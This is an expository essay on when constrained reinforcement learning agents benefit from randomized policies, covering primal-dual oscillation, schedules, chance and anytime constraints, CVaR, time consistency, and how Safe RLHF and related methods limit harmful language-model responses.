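The operator can't ensure the right mixture by dropping the limit, deducting 20 points per incident and letting the agent maximize as usual, because at that penalty the agent is indifferent between "always fast", "always slow" and the right mixture. With any smaller penalty the agent always goes fast and causes three times the permitted incidents, and with any larger one it always goes slow.

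*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. A patrolling agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at its base. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return. An agent that chooses each move by tossing a fair coin spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible result. Suppose the designer instead removes the requirements and gives the agent 1 point per step at the base and some fixed bonus per step in each region. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can. If one bonus is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent moves to that region and never leaves. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same. No choice of bonuses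 makes the patrol that the designer wants the only optimal policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such cases are common. Problems with limits often have only random solutions. Replacing the limit on harm with the right penalty gives a problem without limits, and the random solution must also be optimal for that problem. A problem without limits always has a deterministic solution too, so at least two policies tie.

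A Bayesian could object that an operator who knows how bad an incident is should replace the limit with a fixed penalty per incident. Randomizing would then gain nothing, because a mixture's average score can't exceed that of the better route. This objection is sound if the limit was only the operator's rough way of expressing how bad incidents are. It is weaker if a regulator set the limit, or if each further incident does more damage than the last, for instance because the neighborhood will tolerate a few clipped mirrors a month but not dozens. In those cases no fixed penalty describes what the operator wants, and the mixture is better than either route.

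### A learner that never settles

Often the designer does not know the rewards and risks in advance, so the agent has to learn them. Primal-dual methods, a common approach, also learn the penalty per unit of harm. The algorithm raises the penalty when the agent causes more harm than the limit allows and lowers it when the agent causes less, while the agent keeps adapting its policy to the current penalty.

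On the delivery problem, such a learner cycles between the two routes. Suppose it changes the price by 10 times the gap between expected incidents and the limit, and the price is now 19.5. The agent goes fast, the gap is 0.2, and the price rises to 21.5. The agent then goes slow, the gap is −0.1, and the price falls to 20.5. Another slow trip brings it back to 19.5, and the cycle repeats. The agent takes the fast route on one trip in three, so over time it meets the limit and earns 6 per trip. But no single policy it holds along the way does both. If the engineers stop training and deploy the latest policy, they get an agent that either always goes fast or always goes slow.

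In a small experiment by Lu and colleagues, an agent had two actions, one that earned all the reward and one that counted toward a requirement. The best policy took them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but a standard primal-dual method kept swinging back and forth over 1,000 rounds. The usual guarantees for such methods cover a different policy, which picks at random among all the policies the learner held during training. Engineers would have to store all of those policies, and the limit would hold only on average over the random choice, so any single policy might break it badly.

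Limits near either extreme rarely cause swings. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains informally that when a limit is close to the lowest or highest value any policy can reach, either the task or the constraint dominates. If the delivery agent's operator allowed no incidents, the penalty for each incident could only rise, and the agent would settle on the slow route. The swings appear at intermediate limits, which are also the ones that require the agent to choose its route at random.

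One remedy is to pay the agent a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the available actions. If the bonus has weight τ, the delivery agent's best response to a price λ satisfies

*p*/(1 − *p*) = exp((6 − 0.3λ)/τ).

The agent's probability of going fast now falls gradually as the penalty on harm rises, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at a penalty of 20. With τ = 1, the agent goes fast exactly one third of the time at a penalty of about 22.3, and a careful learner can settle there. Lu and colleagues prove that a method of this kind converges to a single policy close to the best one, and on their two-action problem it did so without oscillating. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) also proves convergence for a regularized method and for an "optimistic" one, which adjusts the policy and the penalty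 using predictions of how each will change.

The entropy bonus gives every action in every state some probability, so the agent no longer randomizes in only one state. In the example with rain and τ = 1, the agent would take the slow route on about one dry trip in a hundred, with no benefit to the operator. That is harmless here, but in another state the unneeded action might be the dangerous one. A smaller τ makes such actions rarer, and Lu and colleagues used 0.01 in their two-action test.

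### Replacing the coin with one draw at the start

The agent can obtain the same averages with less randomness. The simplest way is initial randomization, in which the delivery agent goes fast for the whole run with probability 1/3 and otherwise goes slow. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) proves that, under mild conditions, a problem with *J* limits has a best solution that mixes the occupancy measures of at most *J* + 1 deterministic policies, each depending only on the current state. Earlier work had established this for discounted problems and for processes that always end in finite expected time. The paper extends it to processes that might go on forever under some bad policies.

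With one limit, then, mixing two policies is enough to achieve the best permitted reward, although matching an arbitrary policy on both reward and cost can take three. On the graph of incidents and reward, the best permitted point lies on an edge, so mixing the policies at the two ends of that edge is enough to reach it. A point inside the shape may require mixing the policies at three corners.

The two policies can also be very similar. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* gives an efficient algorithm that breaks a random policy into a sequence of deterministic ones, each differing from the next in exactly one state. In the example with rain, the agent could follow "fast only when dry" with probability 4/5 and "always fast" with probability 1/5. These two policies differ only in the rain, and the average is again 0.1 incidents and 7.6 points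 per trip.

A single draw gives the operator more predictability but makes the harm more uneven. In the version without weather, a third of all 100-trip runs have about 30 incidents, three times the number the limit allows on average. The operator may then want to abandon the result of the draw, but whether that would be rational is a separate question.

### Replacing the coin with a schedule

An agent that can count its trips does not need to randomize. If the limit applies to a batch of 100 trips, the delivery agent may cause 10 expected incidents in total. It can schedule 33 fast trips and 67 slow ones, for 9.9 expected incidents and a reward of 598. Choosing at random before each trip earns an expected 600. The schedule earns 2 points less because reaching the limit exactly would take 33⅓ fast trips, and the agent can only take whole trips.

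| Trips covered by the limit | Fast trips in the best schedule | Reward with the schedule | Expected reward with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 3 | 58 | 60 |
| 100 | 33 | 598 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 5,998 | 6,000 |

The schedule never loses more than 4 points in total, however long the batch, so the loss per trip soon becomes negligible. The schedule also keeps the number of fast trips steadier. An agent that tosses a coin before each of 100 trips will usually go fast between 24 and 43 times. In nearly half of all batches it will go fast more than 33 times, which the scheduled agent never does.

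Schedules work in more complicated problems too. The patrolling agent can spend two steps in one region, one at base, two in the other region and one at base, then repeat. This six-step round gives each place exactly a third of the agent's time, as the coin does on average. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with finitely many states and actions and a single limit on long-run average harm, some round-robin policy of this type is always optimal. The proof requires that no fixed policy can trap the process in separate parts of the state space.

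The same work conjectures that a more flexible rule, called steering, is also optimal. A steering agent has two policies, one that stays under the limit and one that exceeds it, and chooses between them based on its record so far. It needs to store little more than a running average. Engineers still use this idea, for example in *Dual-Regime Absorbing Markov Chain Theory in Remote Estimation* (2026), which studies when a remote sensor should transmit if its average transmission rate is limited. After each cycle, the method compares the current rate with the limit and picks the next policy accordingly. If a steering agent bases its choices on actual incidents, it also corrects for bad luck, which neither a coin nor a fixed schedule can do.

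The changing weight (Lagrange multiplier) that a learner puts on a requirement can serve as this kind of memory. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the weight rises when the agent falls short and drops when it overshoots, so it keeps a running account of the deficit. They therefore train the agent to respond well to any weight, and let the weight keep changing after deployment. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one, and that the reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size of the weight updates. In a simulation of the patrol, the agent's probability of staying in a region jumped between 0 and 1, but it still spent an average of a third of its time there. In a larger version, four regions required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, and all 100 runs met all four requirements.

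An ordinary primal-dual learner that kept learning after deployment would produce similar averages, but more slowly. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' test, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier crossed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the learner changed its behavior only at about 390,000 because it had to relearn the other policy. The shortfall kept growing in the meantime. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds the constraint's running total to the state, and shapes the reward so that the agent has a limited incentive to correct a shortfall. An earlier method imposed an infinite penalty as soon as the total crossed the limit, which suits limits that every run has to meet.

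All of this assumes the limit covers the whole batch. If the operator promised that no individual trip would have more than 0.1 expected incidents, the schedule breaks that promise on every fast trip, because anyone who reads it knows in advance that the trip has 0.3 expected incidents. With a fresh coin flip for each trip, the expected number stays within the limit only until the result of the flip is known.

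### Replacing the coin with noise in the state

The agent can also base its choice on some detail of its situation, such as the weather. The coin raised the delivery agent's reward from 4 to 6 when the agent couldn't see the weather, but only from 7 to 7.6 when it could. Each relevant detail the agent can observe adds new deterministic policies, and some of them come closer to the budget.

The agent can also use a detail irrelevant to the task, if it varies enough. If the agent goes fast whenever the last digit of a microsecond clock is 0, 1 or 2, it takes the fast route on 30% of trips and earns 5.8. If it uses the last three digits and goes fast on 333 of the 1,000 possible values, it earns 5.998. In an atomless process, the agent can choose a set of states with any probability and so meet the budget exactly, as the theorem of Feinberg and Piunovskiy implies. They credit the first results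 of this kind to Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, who studied single-step problems. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, reprove the theorem for more general state spaces. They also show that without the atomless condition, the agent can still match any policy on *d* expected totals by randomizing among at most *d* + 1 actions in each state.

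The idea that noise in the situation can replace a coin flip also came up early in the study of poker. *On Games Involving Bluffing* (Bellman and Blackwell, 1950) analyzes a game in which two players each put 1 into the pot and receive a card, which is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first player folds and loses the 1, or bets another 1. The second player then folds or matches the bet, and if he matches it, the higher card wins.

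In the solution, the second player matches the bet with any card above 1/3. A first player with a card below 1/3 then loses 1 on average whether he folds, which loses his stake, or bluffs, which wins 1 a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise. He should still bluff with two thirds of these poor cards, because the second player then gains nothing by matching more or less often. He could toss a biased coin whenever he gets a poor card, or he could fold with cards below 1/9 and bluff with those between 1/9 and 1/3. Both methods work equally well because all the poor cards are equally bad and his opponent, who cannot see the card, cannot tell a bluff from a strong hand.

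Bellman and Blackwell had expected that players would need to randomize, and reported "considerable surprise" that they did not. They explained that the deal of the cards provides the randomness. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, a deterministic strategy can approximate any random one as closely as desired in games of this type, but they could not prove that an exact deterministic solution always exists. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that a similar deterministic solution to another poker model fails once the first player can choose among many bet sizes, and gives a solution in which players with low hands bluff at random. The delivery agent does not face this difficulty because it has no opponent who adapts to its rule.

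An irrelevant detail must also be independent of the harm. If the clock digits or parcel numbers that select the fast route tended to coincide with busier streets, the agent would take that route at the right rate and still exceed the limit.

### Why one-off decisions gain the most

Randomizing helps most when the agent decides only once. On a single trip, it raises the delivery agent's expected reward by half, from 4 to 6. Over 100 trips under a shared limit, it adds only a third of one percent to what a fixed schedule earns. In between, the gain depends on how close the harm allowance comes to covering a whole number of fast trips. With three trips it does so exactly, so randomizing adds nothing.

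This makes it hard to justify a coin by a limit on averages. Over many trips, the operator will see the average, but a schedule can achieve nearly as much as the coin. When there is only one trip, the coin helps a great deal, but that trip has either 0.3 expected incidents or none, and the average of 0.1 describes a large number of trips that will never take place.

Many one-off decisions are part of a larger set. If 300 delivery agents each make one trip and the limit applies to the whole fleet, the operator can send 100 of them by the fast route instead of randomizing. The case for randomizing is strongest when the limit applies to each decision alone, or when the agents can't divide the allowance among themselves.

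A clinical trial is almost a one-off. Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie (2024) model a trial as a CMDP in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials*. The state records how many patients have received each treatment and how many of them did well, and the policy sets the probability that the next patient gets the standard treatment. The aim is to help as many patients as possible while limiting, for example, the chance of reporting a difference between treatments that are equally good. Although a trial may include hundreds of patients, which is plenty to balance the treatments by schedule, it ends in a single verdict. If the chance of error in that verdict is below the limit, no later verdict can use the remainder.

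Some of the permitted error nearly always goes unused. Fisher's exact test, a standard way of reaching the verdict, works with counts of patients. Because counts are whole numbers, its error rate usually falls just short of the permitted level, as 33 fast trips fall just short of 10 incidents. A statistician could use up the remainder by tossing a biased coin whenever the result falls just short of the threshold, and the trial would then detect real differences slightly more often. But some drugs would then pass or fail on the toss, which a company or a patient would find hard to accept.

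## Which safety constraints call for randomness and which rule it out

Randomizing can help an agent meet a limit on an average or a probability, but not a limit that every possible run has to meet, because then every action the agent might randomly choose has to be acceptable by itself.

Suppose the delivery agent now makes four trips and remembers what happened on earlier ones. Each fast trip has a 0.3 probability of causing one incident and otherwise causes none. The slow route is still harmless. The operator wants to limit incidents to about one per run, and the wording of the limit makes a large difference.

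| Limit on a run of four trips | Best reward with a coin | Reward of a simple rule without a coin | Runs with more than one incident (with the coin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one incident on average | 36.0 | 35.8 | 26% |
| At most a 10% chance of more than one incident | 34.3 | 34.1 | 10% |
| Never more than one incident | 31.2 | 31.2 | 0% |

### Averages and probabilities

When the limit applies to the average number of incidents per run, the agent goes fast on its first three trips and on the fourth with probability 1/3. More than a quarter of runs have two or more incidents, but the average stays within the limit because 31% of runs have none.

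Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a limit on average harm can leave serious harm quite frequent. They use a lottery in which harm is just above a danger threshold τ with probability α and zero otherwise. The average harm is barely more than ατ, so the lottery satisfies any looser limit. A tighter limit prevents this. If harm is never negative and averages at most ατ, then by Markov's inequality it exceeds τ with probability at most α. A designer who wants harm above 10 in at most one run in twenty could cap the average at 0.5. But this cap also forbids some policies that never come near 10, such as one that causes a harm of exactly 1 in every run.

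A chance constraint caps the probability of an event. That probability is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, so randomizing can help for the same reason as before. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, say that expectation and chance constraints both typically require random policies.

In the example, the agent goes fast until its first incident and then usually slows down. If the first incident comes on the first trip, however, it goes fast once more. This uses up 9 of the 10 percentage points. The agent uses the last one by randomizing. If the first incident comes on the second trip, it goes fast on the third with a probability of about 0.16.

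If a second incident happens, the agent goes fast for the rest of the run, because the run has already failed and further incidents don't count against the limit. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) object to chance constraints for this reason. Such constraints treat all violations alike, however large, as long as they are rare.

Flipping a coin adds little in either case because incidents already happen at random. Under the limit on the average, the agent could use a rule of going fast on the fourth trip only if it had an incident on the first. It would then go fast on the fourth trip 30% of the time, close to the 1/3 it needs, and earn 35.8. The operator might find this rule harder to defend than a coin flip, since it adds risk to the runs that began badly.

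A constraint that applies in every state can also call for randomness if it limits an expected value. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2022) studies a company whose customer leaves as soon as he expects to lose by staying. In one example, the company can take an action that earns it 1 at the customer's expense, or one that earns it nothing and benefits him by the same amount. If it chooses between them with equal probability, it earns 1/2 on average, and the customer expects to break even, so he is willing to stay. The only deterministic policy that keeps him earns the company 0.

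### Limits that every run must meet

An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost of a run to stay within the budget with probability one. An anytime constraint requires this of the running total at every step:

P(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ ≤ *B* for every step *k*) = 1.

A limit on total cost and a limit on the running total at every step differ only if some costs can be negative. If the cost is fuel used, for example, refueling is a negative cost. A car may have enough fuel for the whole route, counting what the driver buys on the way, but still run out before it reaches the filling station.

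McMahan and Zhu prove that randomness is useless under an anytime constraint. For every random policy, some deterministic policy earns at least as much expected reward and never incurs a higher cost than the random one could. When a random policy that stays within its budget draws among several actions, each has a positive probability of being chosen. If any of them could lead to exceeding the budget, the policy would exceed it with positive probability, so all of them must be safe. The designer can then keep the action with the highest expected future reward and delete the others. The expected reward doesn't fall, because an average can't exceed its largest term. The worst possible cost doesn't rise, because deleting actions only removes possible runs. Repeating this at every point where the policy randomizes leaves a deterministic policy.

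The Bayesian argument from averages also holds when a safety limit applies to every run, because a mixture can meet that limit only if every plan in it does.

The deterministic policy needs to remember past incidents. With a limit of one incident per run, the delivery agent should go fast until its first incident and slow afterward, which earns 31.2. If it could count trips but not remember incidents, it could go fast only once and would earn 22. McMahan and Zhu show that ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily bad even with one state, two actions and two steps. Randomizing made up for the absent-minded professor's missing memory, but it doesn't help here, because any chance of a second fast trip brings a chance of a second incident.

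McMahan and Zhu find the best policy by adding the running cost to the state and removing every action that might push the total over the budget. This leaves an ordinary planning problem with no constraint.

A serious weakness of strict limits is that the best achievable reward can jump when a cost or a budget changes slightly. Suppose the slow route had a one-in-a-million chance of an incident. No policy could then guarantee at most one incident in four trips, and the operator would have to give up either the guarantee or the deliveries. The same change would hardly affect the 10% limit. Since most real actions carry some tiny risk, designers often have to settle for a chance constraint, and randomizing may then be useful again.

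### Judging a policy by its tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average over a chosen fraction of outcomes at one end of the range, such as the worst tenth. Whether randomizing actions can raise CVaR depends on which end the designer chooses.

Suppose one route always earns 6, and another earns 10 on a quarter of trips and 2 on the rest. The best half of trips averages 6 on either route. If the agent picks a route by a fair coin each time, the best half averages 7, because it now includes all of the tens and most of the sixes. Randomizing doesn't give the worst half the same benefit. The worst half averages 6 on the first route, 2 on the second, and 3 with the coin, which is below 4, the midpoint of the two routes' averages.

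Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023) prove in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* that an agent maximizing the average of its best outcomes sometimes has no optimal deterministic policy, but always has an optimal policy that randomizes between at most two actions. They contrast this with earlier work on cautious agents, for which deterministic policies are usually good enough. In Buchak's theory, too, randomizing helps only agents that like risk.

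That result applies when the agent maximizes CVaR. When CVaR is used to limit harm instead, randomizing can help a cautious operator too. Suppose the agent makes a single trip and the operator allows an average of at most 0.5 incidents in the worst tenth of cases. Always going fast causes incidents on 30% of trips, which fill the whole worst tenth, so the average is 1, which exceeds the limit. Going fast with probability 1/6 reduces incidents to 5% of trips, which fill half of the worst tenth, so the average is exactly 0.5. The agent then earns 5 on average, while the best permitted deterministic policy earns 4.

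### The price of ruling out randomness

With a limit on average harm, a linear program finds the best random policy quickly. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this with the knapsack problem, in which a traveller wants to pack the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Each item becomes a state that the agent reaches with equal probability, where it either takes or leaves the item. Taking an item earns its value and reduces a shared allowance by its size. The best deterministic policy therefore gives the best set of items to pack. If the agent may randomize, it can take an item half the time, which amounts to packing half of it. The problem is then easy, because the agent can take items in order of value relative to size until the bag is full.

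Allowing randomness doesn't make the problem easier under anytime constraints. McMahan and Zhu use the same knapsack argument, and since a deterministic policy always does as well as a random one, the problem is NP-hard with or without randomness. McMahan lists the same difficulty for deterministic policies under chance and almost-sure constraints. Even finding one deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints is NP-hard with a single chance constraint, or with two constraints of the other types.

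McMahan also found a way to approximate the best deterministic policy, which had been an open problem for nearly 25 years for limits on average harm. The method looks for the least harmful policy that earns at least a target reward, instead of the most rewarding policy within the harm limit. The agent carries the target as part of its state. At each step it chooses an action and sets a new target for every possible next state, so that together these targets cover the reward it still has to earn. Dividing up the target is a knapsack problem, which the method solves approximately by rounding rewards. It never rounds the amount of harm, so the policy stays within the limit and loses only a little reward. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

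The method works for a single limit, whether it applies to the average over runs, to every run, or to every moment of every run. It can't handle chance constraints or several limits at once, and McMahan notes that no efficient method can guarantee a good approximation in those cases. The restriction to a single limit matters for applications such as self-driving cars, which have more than one thing to avoid.

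The reward lost by requiring a deterministic policy varies widely. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik, 2022) notes that medicine, for example, generally doesn't allow treatments to be chosen at random for identical patients. It measures the loss in six standard test problems where the agent gets only clues about its true state. When the number of steps was fixed, four of the problems showed very little loss. The exceptions were a maze and a robot that searches a grid for valuable rocks, though the robot lost less than 1% from at least 80% of starting points. When the task had no fixed end, many deterministic policies did substantially worse.

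An agent with a fixed number of steps can follow a timetable and spread its costly inspections over the run. In the open-ended problems, the policies depended only on the agent's current beliefs, so they couldn't do this. The deterministic policies also took longer to compute when the number of steps was fixed. With 20 steps, the solver hit its 1,000-second limit in 23 of 100 cases on one small problem and in 13 of 100 for the rock-hunting robot.

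These losses are only estimates, because Helmeczi and colleagues compared the rewards that their approximate models predicted. For the robot with a small budget, the model predicted a reward of 10.8, but the policy received 6.5 in simulation. An error of that size could hide a large difference between random and deterministic policies.

Montenegro and colleagues instead train with noise and then switch it off. Their guarantee covers several limits on average cost at once. The method suits continuous problems such as steering, where the noise is a slight wobble around a chosen angle and removing it changes little. But if the delivery agent has learned to go fast with probability 1/3, switching off the randomness leaves it with one of its two fixed routes, and neither is close to the mixture.

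Montenegro and colleagues add a term that limits the penalty weight on harm, to keep the learner from oscillating. At the solution, this weight equals the excess over the limit divided by a small constant ω. The weight is therefore positive only when the policy slightly exceeds the limit, so a designer who needs to meet the limit exactly would have to train with a slightly tighter one.

An earlier method, deterministic policy gradient primal-dual, trains without noise in the policy and relies on randomness in the environment to expose the agent to new situations. It handles only one constraint. According to Montenegro and colleagues, the data it needs grows with the eighteenth power of the inverse of the error, so halving the error takes about 260,000 times as much data.

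### Limits on harm in language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores answers with a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. It maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this the standard constrained objective. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers chose the average because neural networks make it hard to enforce a limit on every possible response.

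The average covers both different prompts and the different responses the model might sample for one prompt. Good behavior on one prompt can therefore offset harm on another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's scheme, any response with a cost above 0 is unsafe, and a very harmless response can have a negative cost. In its example, a model gives two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second response is unsafe.

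Peng and colleagues count every negative cost as zero, so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The weight on the positive costs rises as long as the model produces any unsafe responses, and never falls. They tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. After Safe RLHF, the model's average cost was −6.9, well under the limit of 0, but 23% of its responses were still unsafe by the same cost measure. With the new method, 9% were unsafe, and the model was slightly more helpful. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated 54% of responses unsafe after Safe RLHF and 31% after the new method. The new method did better on both measures, but the gap between them suggests that the cost score used in training misses a lot of harm.

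Training alone can't reduce the chance of a harmful response to exactly zero if the model samples its words in the usual way, because every such response keeps some probability, however small.

Hounie and colleagues set a limit for each prompt in the training data: a minimum probability of refusal for each harmful prompt and a maximum for each harmless one. Each example has its own penalty weight, which grows while the model violates that example's limit. Because some examples may be mislabeled or unusually hard, the method can loosen individual limits, but doing so adds a penalty that grows with the square of the loosening. Hounie and colleagues report fewer extreme violations on small models, with performance largely intact. Separate limits prevent good results on one prompt from offsetting a violation on another, but they still allow the model to respond randomly to each prompt, so a model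 required to refuse with probability 0.95 may still comply one time in twenty.

Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to protect a model's safety training while developers fine-tune it for a new task. For each of 5,000 safe answers, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give it, as a drop in log-probability. At most 5% of the answers may drop by more than 0.1. The number of violations changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and they replace it with a smoother upper bound. In their main experiments, this bound counts each answer as ten times its drop, or zero if the answer has become more likely. The model therefore trains under a limit on the average drop, which may be at most 0.005 with improvements counted as zero. By Markov's inequality, this limit guarantees that no more than 5% of the answers drop by more than 0.1.

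The method reportedly beat earlier defenses consistently in tests on three open models and three tasks, with harmful examples making up half of the fine-tuning data in the main test. In practice, its limit differs from a plain limit on the average because it is very tight and doesn't let improvements on some answers offset losses on others.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole range of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of harm. This is a chance constraint at every level at once, so mixing can still help. In training, they use a looser condition. They rank each model's responses by cost, add up the new model's improvements over the reference at each rank, and require a minimum total. Ranks where the new model is worse count as zero,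 so the model could meet the condition by reducing mild harms while its worst responses got worse. Giving more weight to the worst ranks reduces this risk. In their experiments, the method produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF and was about as helpful.

A system can also screen a model's output as the model writes. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, track how much of a harm budget remains, as McMahan and Zhu do. Their system, InferenceGuard, repeatedly samples several continuations at random from the model and keeps the best ones, heavily penalizing any that are predicted to exhaust the budget.

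Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this setup stays within the budget with probability one, if any policy can. In their tests, all responses from a model with prior safety training stayed within the budget, but only 91% did from a model without it. The theorem applies to a perfect search, while the real system samples a limited number of continuations and may have to guess how they will end. The tests left out jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

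### When an average is the right limit

McMahan and Zhu object that an average is often the wrong way to think about safety. A car that runs out of fuel stops even if it had enough on average, and an agent's good average doesn't help a person it has harmed.

The objection holds for fuel, because a car that runs out halfway gains nothing from the fuel left over on other journeys. But some harms add up. Climate damage depends on total carbon dioxide, so a van that emits ten kilograms on Monday and none on Tuesday does the same damage as one that emits five on each day. Delays are similar only while they stay short. Thirty seconds for each of 120 customers is a nuisance, but an hour for one of them may mean a missed train. A limit on the average makes sense when twice the harm is about twice as bad and it matters little who suffers it or when. Clipped mirrors may meet that test if the operator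 pays for repairs, but injuries to pedestrians don't.

The actual number of incidents also has to come close to the average. If the delivery agent tosses its biased coin before each of 10,000 trips, it will cause about 1,000 incidents, with a 95% chance that the number is within 6% of that. Over ten trips, it has a 7% chance of causing at least three incidents, when the expected number is one. If it tosses the coin only once and follows the result on every trip, more trips don't bring the total any closer to the limit.

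*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) limits the expected cost, arguing that enforcing safety on every sample would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization", in which the worst case dominates training. This is a fair criticism of strict limits, since a single mislabeled example could then determine how the whole model behaves. It applies less to the limits used by Hounie and colleagues, which can be relaxed for such examples.

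Even where an average is the right limit, the operator may not need to randomize, because emissions add up over many trips and a fixed schedule does almost as well. A real van has to both limit its average emissions and never run out of fuel. McMahan's approximation method can't handle two constraints at once, so it can't help an operator who wants a deterministic policy that satisfies both.

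## Whether to stand by the draw once it is made

Suppose the delivery agent has one trip to make and tosses its usual coin, which picks the fast route with probability 1/3. If the coin lands on "fast", the expected number of incidents on the trip is three times the limit. If it lands on "slow", the trip will earn 4, but the agent could expect to earn 6 by tossing again. After either result, an agent that solves its problem afresh will conclude that it should toss again, and if it always acts on that conclusion, it will never make the trip.

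Zollman finds a similar difficulty in theories that let a mixture be strictly better than one of its parts. A person who prefers the mixture and then learns that the coin has picked the worse part is worse off by her own standards. She would rather not know the result, and she would like to toss again. Zollman's air traveller could have this regret, so she would want a friend to toss the coin and book the ticket without telling her which trip she has. The regret can't arise for a Bayesian, who tosses a coin only to break ties.

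Unlike the traveller, the delivery agent ends up with less reward than the mixture after a "slow" result and more after a "fast" one. The operator's limit is the only reason not to go through with the fast trip.

### When the best plan changes along the way

The same problem arises even when the agent does not randomize. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a limit on an expected frequency can produce a plan that is best at the start but not later. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through the example. An agent ends up in one of three regions and stays there forever. With probability 1/2 it lands in a region that pays nothing, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it chooses between two actions. Action *a* leads to a region that pays $10 per step, with 5% of its time in bad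 states. Action *b* leads to a region that pays $20 per step, with 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

From the start, the two plans come to

*a*: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125,

*b*: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

Only *a* is admissible. But for an agent that begins at the fork, *b* has a share of 0.1, which is within the limit, and yields twice the reward. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any point the plan reaches. A problem that obeys the principle is time-consistent, because solving it again later gives no reason to change the plan.

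Chong and colleagues preserve a form of the principle by adjusting the limit. If the agent reaches a point with probability *q*, and its plan causes average harm *h* when it ends up elsewhere, then a limit *w* leaves it an allowance of

(*w* − (1 − *q*)*h*) / *q*.

At the fork, the limit becomes (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05. In their terms, the agent has spent 0.075 of its budget on the way, and only *a* stays within the remaining 0.05. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, an optimal plan remains optimal at every point it can reach, provided the limit changes in this way.

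"Spent" is an odd word here, because an agent at the fork may not have caused any harm yet. The missing 0.075 covers harm in a region that the agent now knows it will never enter. Chong and colleagues concede that this complaint is legitimate, and their "squander or save" example strengthens it. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, in expectation, and has a small chance ε of winning a lottery. If he loses, he can buy a yacht and be broke 40% of the time, or do without it and be broke 20% of the time. If he wins, he can squander the money or save it. Provided he would do without the yacht after losing, the chance of being broke that he is allowed after winning is 0.2 + 0.1/ε. With a 1% chance of winning, that comes to 10.2, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. He is therefore allowed to squander everything because he was unlikely to win, rather than because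 he is now rich.

In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) give numbers for a version of this example with a 10% chance of winning. After a win, squandering is worth 50 and leads to certain bankruptcy, while saving is worth 30 with a 5% risk of bankruptcy. After a loss, squandering is worth 20 with a 40% risk, and saving is worth 10 with a 20% risk. They conclude that the person should save in both cases, for an average of 12. But squandering only after a win averages 14, with a total risk of 0.28, which is within the limit of 0.3. If he may also randomize, he can average 17.75 by saving after a win and squandering after a loss with a probability of about 0.64, which exposes most losers to the 40% risk of bankruptcy.

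A limit on variance can even make an agent seek losses. In another of Chow and Pavone's examples, the first stage has a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second stage always has a cost of 10, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. An agent with a tighter limit will choose a second-stage cost of 20 whenever the first-stage cost was 0, so that the total is always 20.

### The agent's own coin

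Under the adjusted limit, the delivery agent should follow its coin toss. The coin lands on "fast" with probability 1/3, and the slow route causes no harm, so the allowance after "fast" is 0.1/(1/3) = 0.3, exactly what the fast route uses. After "slow", the allowance is (0.1 − 1/3 × 0.3)/(2/3) = 0, which leaves none for a second toss.

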